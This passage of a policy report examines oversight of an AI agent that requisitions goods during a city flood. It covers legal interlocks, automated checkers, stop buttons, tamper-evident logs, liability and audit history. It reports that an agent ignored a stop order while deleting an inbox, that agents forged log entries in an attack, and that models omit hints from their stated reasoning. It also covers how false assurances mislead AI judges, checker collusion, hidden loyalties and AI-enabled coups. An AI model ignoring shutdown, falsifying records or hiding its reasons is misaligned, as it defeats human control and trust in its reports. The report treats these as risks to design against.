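The most practical lesson from the model is that corrections can hide the quality of the original work, which Azevedo calls masking. In a reconstruction of a software company's workflow, the work at one stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% afterwards. A manager who saw only the 90% might stop reviewing that stage, and its quality would fall back to 62%. The flood city should therefore keep the agent's original drafts as well as the orders that officers corrected, and judge the agent by the drafts.

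Azevedo tested the model almost entirely on simulations built from its own assumptions. In these simulations, reviewers catch the same share of errors however tired or busy they are, agents don't learn to get around them, and every decision is either right or wrong. Azevedo didn't compare the model with strong existing methods for allocating review. In one simulation, directing review to the most uncertain items raised quality from 54.5% to 57.9%, a modest gain that might disappear with real reviewers.

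### Legal checks at machine speed

Another approach is to have people make the decisions beforehand and let software apply them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a detailed version called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The paper describes AULA as "judgment written in advance" and compares it to an investor setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares.

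Under AULA, the city would register its agent in the name of an identified legal person, here the city itself. Lawyers would write the agent's authority as a contract with clauses in both ordinary language and code. A program called the legal interlock would check every proposed claim against those clauses before the claim took effect and return one of four verdicts: allow, deny, forward or escalate. Only an escalation would need the responsible person's attention. As with the authorisation server in the city's grant, an approval would cover only the exact act that the person saw.

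Fixed clauses can handle a price limit or a list of suppliers. For a vaguer standard, such as whether a message misleads customers, AULA uses a separate evaluator that reads the ordinary language. If an order satisfies the code but seems to break the wording, the contract can send it to a person. The most serious claims can require approval from two independently run interlocks.

AULA goes further than that server by having the contract limit how many escalations an agent may raise. If the agent exceeds the limit, the interlock narrows its powers or requires a second approver. This would stop a faulty agent from overwhelming the duty officer, but a real flood also produces many unusual cases at once, so the limit could cut the agent's authority when the city most needed it. A city would have to set the limit using records from a bad flood.

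Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the clauses will leave things out and that AULA can't control how carefully a person considers an escalation. AULA records a name against each approval, so an investigator could later identify an officer who approved everything, but only after the bad orders had gone out. The technical specification is unfinished, and the researchers haven't yet published how much delay the interlock adds or how much harm it prevents. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to measure the harm prevented. AULA is promising, but there is no evidence yet that it would work in a flood.

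### Why automated checkers aren't enough

A separate check can help even when the same model does the checking. *SEAM* (2026) gave harmful tasks to agents that operate computers, and separately asked the same models whether to stop or proceed with those tasks. One model, with extended reasoning switched off, carried out 354 of 450 harmful tasks. When asked separately, it answered "stop" to 189 of those 354, so letting that answer block the action would have cut the number to 165. Another model, using extended reasoning, carried out 78 of 445, and the same check would have cut that to 9.

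Those are large reductions, but 165 harmful actions is still a lot, and a checker that stops harmful tasks may stop some legitimate ones too. Yan measured both kinds of error in a related system, which used an AI model to classify an agent's tools by their consequences. When Yan simulated a ban on one type of action, the system missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced that to 11%, but raised the rate of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the model's mistakes were high-confidence classifications, so human review of uncertain cases caught few of them.

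Checkers can also believe false assurances. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. An agent or an attacker could exploit this by falsely adding "checked by the state flood centre" to an order. Telling the checker to ignore all earlier findings may not fully solve this, because the study found that suppressing the influence of such claims could also remove helpful corrections.

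Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that two AI systems may share weaknesses or even collude, and they suggest using different models and organisations for different checks. In their design, a checker that learns from an officer's past decisions can restrict the agent or ask for another approval, but can never give the agent more power. The checker could still mistakenly block the requisition of pumps that a town needs, so officers should be able to see and reverse its refusals quickly.

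### Who can stop the agent

The duty officer's right to stop the agent may be useless if the city doesn't control the software. In Nextgov, Sidney argues that federal contracts should secure access to logs, notice of changes and the right to intervene. Without such terms, a city whose vendor hosts the agent might have to call the vendor's help desk to stop it during a flood.

Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. The duty officer, a deputy or the cluster's administrator could each have a button that blocks new claims at once, while only the emergency manager could lift the block. The system would still need to verify who pressed the button, because an attacker who could stop the agent during a flood might do as much damage as one who could misuse it.

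The button should also work without the agent's cooperation. In a case Yan describes, an agent started deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and it kept going after she told it to stop. Blocking the account the agent uses to send orders would be more reliable than instructing the agent to stop.

#### Microsoft's draft code

Developers could also train agents to accept being stopped. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the models would have to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and organisations using them couldn't override this requirement. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task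 if it can't complete it without breaking a rule.

An agent with requisition powers should give priority to reporting its failure early enough for a person to take over. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, linked the urgency of the discussion to the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

But the code is still a draft, and Microsoft hadn't used it to train any model when it published the draft. The company expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, training would make a model more likely to accept shutdown but wouldn't guarantee it, so the city would still need its own stop button.

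### What happens to orders in progress

Stopping requisitions partway can leave pumps in transit, a builder without equipment and a computing job suspended in memory. The city should decide in advance how to handle a halt at each stage of a requisition.

| State of the claim when someone halts the agent | Default action | What happens to the displaced party |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has drafted the order but not sent it | Hold it for the duty officer | Nothing changes |
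| The hire firm has the order but hasn't accepted it | Withdraw it and phone the firm | The builder keeps the pumps |
| The firm has accepted, but the pumps are in its yard | The officer confirms or cancels within fifteen minutes | The firm tells the builder that delivery is uncertain |
| The pumps are running | A named crew takes charge and keeps them running | The builder waits until the crew releases them |
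| The cluster has suspended a job for a forecast | The forecast finishes unless the officer stops it | The job resumes when the forecast ends |

Phoning the firm also matters legally. Blycha and colleagues explain that withdrawing an agent's authority doesn't necessarily release its principal from dealings with someone who relied on that authority in good faith, unaware of the change. If the hire firm accepts the order one minute after the halt, the city may still owe it for the pumps. AULA would send the withdrawal to suppliers' systems and record when each received it. A phone call at a known time would do much the same for one hire firm.

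Restoring displaced work shouldn't depend on the halted agent. If the agent suspends the planners' simulation and then crashes, the simulation could stay frozen for days. The scheduler could give the agent the processors for thirty minutes at a time and resume the simulation when that time ran out, unless the agent had renewed its claim. During a halt, the duty officer would need to renew the claim by hand to keep a useful forecast running.

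#### When stopping is dangerous

It is safe to turn off an agent that only buys fuel, but turning off an agent that also controls pumps keeping water out of a substation could flood the building. The city therefore needs separate controls for stopping new claims and stopping equipment. Stopping new claims should leave the pumps running under a simple local control, such as a float switch that responds to the water level.

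Halting new claims can also endanger people if the agent was about to order a generator for a clinic. The duty officer should get a list of the agent's unfinished orders and the suppliers' phone numbers as soon as the halt takes effect. The list has to be kept outside the agent's system, preferably with a printed copy, and officers should practise using it before the flood season. If ordering by hand takes them forty minutes, the city will know to expect about that much delay from a halt.

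### The US federal rules

In its April 2025 rules for US federal agencies, Memorandum M-25-21, the White House budget office (OMB) recognised that human approval isn't always practicable. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used in safety-critical functions of emergency services is high-impact. A system can qualify even if a person oversees it, so an agency can't avoid the rules by having an officer approve every order.

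Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. If a use doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must safely stop it. For the flood agent, that would mean arranging for people to take over the pumps before switching the agent off.

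A footnote gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for a person's approval wouldn't be practicable. The agency must still decide how to oversee the mechanism. The example supports letting software start a pump the city already owns much more than it supports letting software take someone else's pump, because taking it harms the owner and there is usually time to phone someone for approval.

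The rules also have gaps that matter for requisition. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within thirty days, but the emergency could be over by then. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. People who interact with a pilot should be able to opt out "when possible", but this doesn't help the owner of a requisitioned truck, because requisition is compulsory.

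The memorandum's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would cover the flood agent that judges need, but not a fixed program that ordered twelve pumps whenever the river passed four metres. Yet that program could displace the same builder. The memorandum's rules bind federal agencies, not cities. They set no limit on how many orders one person may supervise, so a federal agency could assign one officer to 1,200 orders an hour and would have to decide for itself whether that was suitable oversight.

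## Who answers for the use of the power afterwards?

An officer responsible for 1,200 orders an hour will not see most of them before they go out. Reviewers can still examine the orders later if the right records exist, but the US government kept poor records of its priority orders during Covid-19. Later review also relies on officials willing to report abuse, and an AI agent that does whatever it is told could replace some of those officials.

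Suppose the flood city's council adds diesel to the goods its agent may requisition. One night the agent claims 2,000 litres that a wholesaler had promised to a dialysis clinic for its backup generator. The grant protects dialysis clinics, but this one opened in May and nobody put it on the city's list. The duty officer approves the order at quarter past two. The power fails at five, the clinic closes for two days, and eleven patients have to travel to a hospital forty kilometres away.

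### The record of one claim

To reconstruct what happened, a reviewer would need nine entries in the audit trail.

| Entry | What it contains for the diesel | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Grant in force | That night's version of the grant, the list of protected users and the unused part of each cap | The clinic was missing from the list |
| Trigger evidence | The gauge reading, flood warning and mayor's signed declaration, with times | Whether the emergency powers were active |
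| Model version | The exact model, its instructions, its settings and the tools it could use | Whether a recent update changed its behaviour |
| Inputs | The forecast and the wholesaler's stock list, as the agent received them | The stock list showed the diesel as unsold |
| Alternatives considered | Two other wholesalers, with their prices and delivery times | Whether the agent could have bought from a willing seller |
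| Order | Quantity, site, price, deadline and the credential that authorised it | Whether the order stayed within the grant |
| Displaced parties | The clinic, or a note that nobody asked who was expecting the fuel | Whether anyone could have warned the clinic |
| Human actions | The officer opened the order at 2:14:05 and approved it at 2:14:13 | The review took eight seconds |
| Outcome | The pumps used 600 litres and 1,400 were left over | The city needed less than a third of what it took |

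An ordinary purchasing log would include the order and the approval, but probably not who was displaced by the order or what the outcome was. The people who receive the goods should confirm the outcome, since the agent may only have a record that a tanker left the depot. FEMA lost track of about 38% of its shipments to Puerto Rico after Hurricanes Irma and Maria, according to HSToday, a news site on homeland security. A later automated tool improved tracking, but discrepancies remained.

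The software should save the alternatives as the agent looks them up, because an agent that compiled the list afterwards could include options it never considered.

#### Protecting the log

The city can make later changes to the log easy to detect by linking its entries. Each entry gets a digest, like the one that ties an approval to an order, but calculated from both the entry and the digest before it:

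d(n) = H(entry n, d(n − 1))

where H is the function that produces the digest. If someone alters entry 57 a week later, its digest no longer matches the one that the software used for entry 58. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later digest, though, so the city should send the latest one to an outsider, such as the state auditor, every ten minutes. After that, nobody could rewrite anything older than ten minutes without the auditor being able to detect it.

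Linking doesn't stop anyone from writing a false entry, as some agents did during the Hugging Face attack. The systems that carry out the agent's requests should therefore write the entries, and the agent should have no access to the log. Auditors should also compare the log with suppliers' receipts, because a receipt with no matching entry would reveal an omitted claim.

#### Why the agent's own explanation isn't enough

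The clinic will want to know why the agent chose its diesel. The agent's answer may give a reviewer something to check, but it isn't good evidence by itself. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. Both models are old, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what determined the answer.

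Rerunning the decision is a better test. A reviewer could give the same model the same inputs a hundred times, then add the clinic to the protected list and run it another hundred times. If the agent claimed the clinic's diesel in 96 of the first hundred runs and none of the second, the incomplete list would very probably explain the claim. The test works only if the vendor still has that version of the model, so the city's contract should require the vendor to keep it for as long as people can sue.

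Caputo is more hopeful about learning an AI system's reasons. Researchers are developing ways to inspect a model's internal workings and monitor its reasoning, and Caputo thinks these could eventually give people a fuller guarantee of legitimacy than human agencies do. Until then, a reviewer should rely on the saved inputs and the reruns.

### The clinic's complaint

A clinic whose fuel delivery hasn't arrived can't complain to the city until it learns that the city took the diesel for its pumps. Each requisition order should therefore carry a claim number and a telephone number, which the supplier must pass on to any customer it delays. If the clinic called before its power failed, an officer could send it some of the diesel that the pumps weren't going to use, which would be much better than any later remedy.

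The city should then give written reasons, taken from the log, within a few days. It should admit that its list was out of date, that the stock list was wrong and that the officer spent eight seconds on the order. It should also add the clinic to its list and look for other clinics that have opened since the last revision. Other cities that use the same agent and the same wholesaler's data need to hear about the error.

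Compensation is harder to get. The city may owe the clinic nothing for disrupting its contract, as with the builder's pumps. If the order was priority-rated, the clinic probably couldn't sue the wholesaler either. The council could fix this by promising to pay displaced parties' documented costs up to a ceiling. If the clinic spent $14,000 on ambulances and a hired generator, that would be small compared with the agent's limit of $200,000 a night. Paying it from the flood budget would also make city officials notice what the city's claims cost other people.

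The clinic could also ask a court to declare the claim unlawful. It would argue that the grant protects dialysis clinics, and the city would reply that the grant protects only the clinics on its list. The flood would be over by the hearing, and American courts usually dismiss disputes that have ended, though they make an exception for short-lived wrongs likely to recur. Judges also tend to defer to officials' judgments in an emergency. Judges can more easily use the log to check whether the trigger conditions were met and whether the officer had authority to approve the order.

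### Who is responsible for the mistake?

Four parties contributed to the clinic's loss. The vendor built the agent, and the operator, a contractor, runs it for the city at night.

| Party | Case against it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | Approved the order in eight seconds | The screen didn't mention the clinic, and officials often have immunity for good-faith judgments |
| City | Left the clinic off its list | State emergency laws often protect governments from damages claims over disaster work |
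| Vendor | Built an agent that treated a stock list as certain | The agent met the city's specification, and the contract limits the vendor's liability |
| Operator | Didn't check that the wholesaler's data was current | Its contract only required it to keep the system running |

All four defences are plausible, and if they all succeed, the clinic bears the whole loss even though everyone agrees that the city shouldn't have taken its diesel. Criminal law probably wouldn't help, because the Defense Production Act punishes only wilful violations, and nobody meant to take fuel from a dialysis clinic.

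European law will soon cover part of this gap. From 9 December 2026, EU countries are due to apply new product liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by a defective agent could then seek compensation from its maker without proving negligence. But the rules protect only individuals, so the clinic couldn't use them to recover its costs.

The simplest solution is for the city to accept responsibility for every claim its agent makes. It would pay the clinic first and then try to recover the money from the vendor or the operator under their contracts. This is fairer than making the clinic work out which of four parties caused the error. The city would sometimes pay for a vendor's mistake, but unlike the clinic, it had a chance to choose the agent and negotiate the vendor's contract.

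### How well do governments audit these powers?

The Defense Production Act's record during Covid-19 is discouraging, given how few orders there were to track. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) identified 25 priority-rated contracts for medical supplies, worth about $3.3 billion. The federal contract database, which held more than 72,000 Covid-19 entries, had no field for priority ratings. Only four of the 25 contracts had their rating noted there, and FEMA's contracting officers had added those notes on their own initiative. A hospital that lost supplies to one of the other 21 contracts couldn't have learned from the database that a rating was involved.

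The White House Coronavirus Task Force made the final decision on most uses of the Act for medical supplies. Under an expedited procedure, it had one hour to object, and silence counted as approval, so an auditor can't tell whether anyone read the request.

Inexperience made matters worse. Only three of 20 contracting officers at the Department of Health and Human Services had used the priority power before. A 2019 exercise had found that officials were unclear about how to use the Act in a pandemic, but the department told GAO that it hadn't acted on the exercise's recommendations before the Covid-19 pandemic began.

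GAO recommended better reporting, and in July 2021 the White House budget office created a way to collect the missing Covid-19 records (Russell 2025, *Defense Production Act*, GAO testimony to Congress). Agencies had awarded most of the contracts more than a year earlier.

Outside the pandemic, the government doesn't know exactly how often it uses priority ratings. Russell put the total at over 2.5 million between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, nearly all military. But the Defense Department supplied only a rough estimate based on its number of prime contracts, which presumably leaves out the ratings that contractors passed on to their suppliers. Homeland Security's figure was about 1,500, few enough for the department to keep a full record of each one. FEMA officials said that nearly half of those 1,500 helped deliver supplies for disaster recovery.

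#### Six million masks

In March 2020 a state asked FEMA for six million N95 masks. FEMA approved 4.5 million, and its request system, WebEOC, recorded the delivery of 1.4 million. When inspectors later asked about the rest, officials couldn't say whether FEMA had delivered them or cancelled the request.

The case comes from DHS OIG's *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. WebEOC held 4,280 requests for protective equipment and ventilators, but the version that FEMA's leaders used for decisions had only 2,772. Staff had removed duplicates and corrected errors by hand without recording how. The two versions also disagreed about what FEMA had supplied:

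| Item | Supplied, according to WebEOC | Supplied, according to the leaders' version |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 136.3 million | 37.3 million |
| N95 masks | 93.8 million | 56.8 million |
| Surgical masks | 19.0 million | 33.5 million |
| Gowns | 0.6 million | 5.2 million |

Some of the difference is legitimate because staff also added supplies from the national stockpile, but nobody could work out how much. FEMA produced a guide to its cleaning method in November 2020, but the inspectors couldn't test the method because FEMA had kept nothing linking the requests in one version to those in the other.

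FEMA's reasons for distributing the masks as it did were equally hard to establish. Officials considered case numbers, deaths, intensive care beds and vulnerable populations, among other things, but couldn't tell the inspectors how they had assessed or weighted each factor. FEMA handled ventilators better, requiring states to answer a standard questionnaire and having a process for explaining its decision to those it turned down.

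Officials said they hadn't written down the process for masks because it kept changing. That is a reasonable excuse for the first few days of a pandemic but a weak one for later months. An AI agent could save every version of its instructions automatically. Software could also have prevented some of the duplicates, which users created by pressing a "Split" button more than once. But somebody would still have to decide how to weigh deaths in one state against a shortage of beds in another.

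Even a complete FEMA log might not have shown who made the decisions. White House task force officials often bypassed FEMA's process for distributing ventilators, according to NBC News reporting cited in *Data management issues hurt FEMA's PPE distribution in early pandemic* (Becker's Hospital Review). Similarly, if a mayor can order trucks by phoning the hire firm, the flood agent's log will be missing those orders, even if every entry in it is accurate.

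FEMA accepted the inspectors' recommendation to document how it allocates scarce supplies and promised to finish by July 2022. AI Analytics (2021), a site that republishes inspectors' data, lists the recommendation as still open, though its entry may be out of date.

### When the officials are the problem

The mistakes so far have been honest. Suppose instead that the mayor tells the flood agent to take trucks from companies that support a rival candidate. Each requisition would look lawful by itself, because the river is high, the agent takes no more than three trucks a night, and the owners receive prompt payment.

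An auditor would have to compare the claims with each other. If 10% of the city's truck owners support the rival and the agent chose owners at random, the chance that at least four of six trucks would belong to the rival's supporters is about 0.13%. Such a result wouldn't prove abuse, since those owners might be nearest the river, but it would be a good reason to question the mayor. The auditor would need lists of both the trucks the agent took and those it didn't.

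If city staff had requisitioned the trucks themselves, a clerk might have noticed the pattern first. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that human staff are an important check on the US executive branch. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, must obey the law, and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have strong reasons to resist abuses of power. A clerk can refuse, tell a newspaper or resign. An AI system built to obey wouldn't fear prosecution or have a crisis of conscience, and one system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy.

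Staff don't always resist, and they sometimes obstruct lawful orders they dislike. O'Keefe accepts that employees can be wicked but points out that each can do only limited damage. The argument seems right about the direction of the change, but its force depends on how many people the agent replaces. The flood agent might replace the clerk who writes the truck orders, but the removals company's drivers and dispatchers would still see what was happening.

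#### AI-enabled coups

The most extreme version of this worry is that a few people could use AI to seize a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who wanted to take power have always needed many others to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove that need in three ways. Leaders could deploy systems loyal to them personally, a developer could build in a secret loyalty, or a small group could get exclusive access to the most capable systems.

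A national agent with emergency requisition powers could collect trucks, fuel and communications equipment under the cover of a disaster. If it could also preempt computing jobs, its controllers might cut off the AI systems their opponents use. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments make rules against such uses, test models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions.

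Their argument is about future AI systems and isn't based on a real case. A coup also needs people or machines that can hold buildings, which a purchasing agent can't do. The flood city faces little risk of a coup, but a national system with wide powers over transport and computing would justify their precautions even if the chance of one were small.

#### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One response is to design AI agents to refuse unlawful orders, as a human clerk might. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that obey the law even when the person instructing them wants them to break it. A flood agent built this way would refuse to requisition a newspaper's delivery vans if the law or the grant didn't allow it.

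This works less well when the law is loosely written. O'Keefe acknowledges that laws will always have gaps, that clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and that using a loophole is legal by definition. If a statute lets the mayor take "any property necessary to protect life", an agent could follow it faithfully and still take the vans. The mayor's trucks pose the same problem, because an agent that sees only a request for three vehicles from a named depot cannot know the motive.

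The main objection to the proposal is that it gives an AI agent, or the company that trained it, a veto over elected officials. An agent might refuse a lawful claim during a flood because it misread a statute. A company could also train its models to refuse requests that the company simply dislikes. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court in the Anthropic supply-chain case accepted the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

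How much of a veto the agent's refusal would be depends on what happens next. If the agent declines, reports why, and leaves the officer free to send the order by hand, a mistaken refusal delays the order by only a few minutes. The officer also has to sign the order themselves, which is roughly what happens when a clerk refuses to sign. The agent shouldn't try to stop the officer or sabotage the order. But if the city has dismissed everyone who knows how to order pumps without the agent, nobody can override the refusal in time. A city that wants an agent capable of refusing therefore needs to keep enough trained staff to work without it.

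O'Keefe would also give the legislature a say before the government uses such a system. Congress would ban AI from the areas most open to abuse, then pass a law for each system it decided to allow. The president would have to submit a detailed proposal covering test results, safeguards and authorised users. Congress could set an end date and make the approval end if any safeguard was broken. O'Keefe suggests areas including prosecutions and domestic military deployments but not requisition, though the list isn't meant to be complete.

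The difficulty is that Congress is slow and has little technical expertise. O'Keefe proposes a new congressional office with its own AI specialists, divided between the parties. That might help with expertise but wouldn't do much about gridlock. The flood city's equivalent could be a council vote on each major version of the agent, which would be manageable if small security fixes didn't need one.

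### Emergencies that don't end

A city can use an agent well in the first week of a flood and still be using its emergency powers a year later. Governments have tried several ways to prevent this, which differ most importantly in what happens to those powers if the legislature does nothing.

Under a sunset clause, the power ends unless the legislature renews it. Congress has reauthorised parts of the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every seventeen months, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the past forty years the Act has lapsed at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and for several weeks in late 2025. Sunsets have therefore rarely ended the power, and when they did, the timing had little to do with need. The earlier lapse covered the whole Gulf War. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) describes how President George H. W. Bush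 issued an executive order that copied some of the Act's provisions. If the power expires during an emergency, officials may simply turn to a substitute with weaker rules.

Renewal doesn't guarantee a careful review either. The stopgap law that extended the Act in September 2026 also covered flood insurance, a delay to new hemp rules, and trade preferences for Haiti, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). An earlier renewal, in 2014, weakened oversight. In 2009, Congress had created a committee to report on every use of the Act. The committee was supposed to have an executive director, but no president ever appointed one. The 2014 law dropped the requirement for a director and limited the committee's reports to priorities and allocations.

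The US president can renew a national emergency every year without a vote. Congress can pass a resolution to end one, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 when both houses voted to end the emergency over the Mexican border. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses.

State emergency powers can last much longer when the governor can renew them without the legislature. Hawaii limits emergency proclamations to sixty days, but its governor kept Covid-19 powers in force for two years by issuing one proclamation after another. Pennsylvania's governor had similarly renewed a disaster declaration over opioid deaths every ninety days since 2018. In 2021 the state's voters changed the constitution so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. This forced the legislature to decide whether to continue the opioid declaration. It declined,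 and the declaration ended that August, which may or may not have been good for people addicted to opioids.

The flood city's grant follows the Pennsylvania model, since the emergency manager can extend it only once before the council has to vote. The council should vote on the agent's powers separately from the budget, with a list of recent claims in front of it. It should also choose an end date outside the flood season.

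#### Inspectors and public reports

Independent inspectors can find things that a legislature wouldn't, but they are slow. The audit that uncovered the missing masks came out eighteen months after the state's request. In 2026 the same inspector general's office was still adding up the pandemic's costs. It put FEMA's spending on ineligible recipients and unallowable or unsupported costs at more than $13.5 billion, according to HSToday's *FEMA COVID-19 Pandemic Response Allowed More Than $13 Billion in Improper Payments*. The office's investigations had led to 303 convictions by April. Those convictions should deter some fraud, but they didn't help hospitals that were short of masks in 2020.

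Inspectors also need protection from the people they inspect. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen federal inspectors general at once. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. A city's mayor should therefore not be able to dismiss whoever audits the flood agent, which is another reason to use the state auditor. The auditor should also have direct access to the log, so that a review can start the morning after a flood without waiting for the city to hand over records.

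Public reporting lets displaced parties and journalists look for problems too. FEMA already sends Congress an annual report on the priority and allocation powers, and the one for 2020 was the fourteenth. Those reports didn't prevent the gaps that GAO found in the contract database. Presidents have also regularly waived some of the Act's requirements for financial incentives, including the need for an act of Congress above a set amount. The Congressional Research Service gives examples from Biden in 2023 and Trump in 2026.

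H.R. 7688, the pending bill to renew the Act, would abolish that waiver, though it would also abolish the requirement for an act of Congress. The bill would create a dashboard of all agency actions under the Act. The flood city could publish something similar within a day of each claim, showing what the agent took, from whom, for which site, and how much the city used. The city might have to delay details that would help a thief or reveal which sites were undefended. The dialysis clinic's entry would show 2,000 litres taken and 600 used, the sort of gap a local reporter would ask about.
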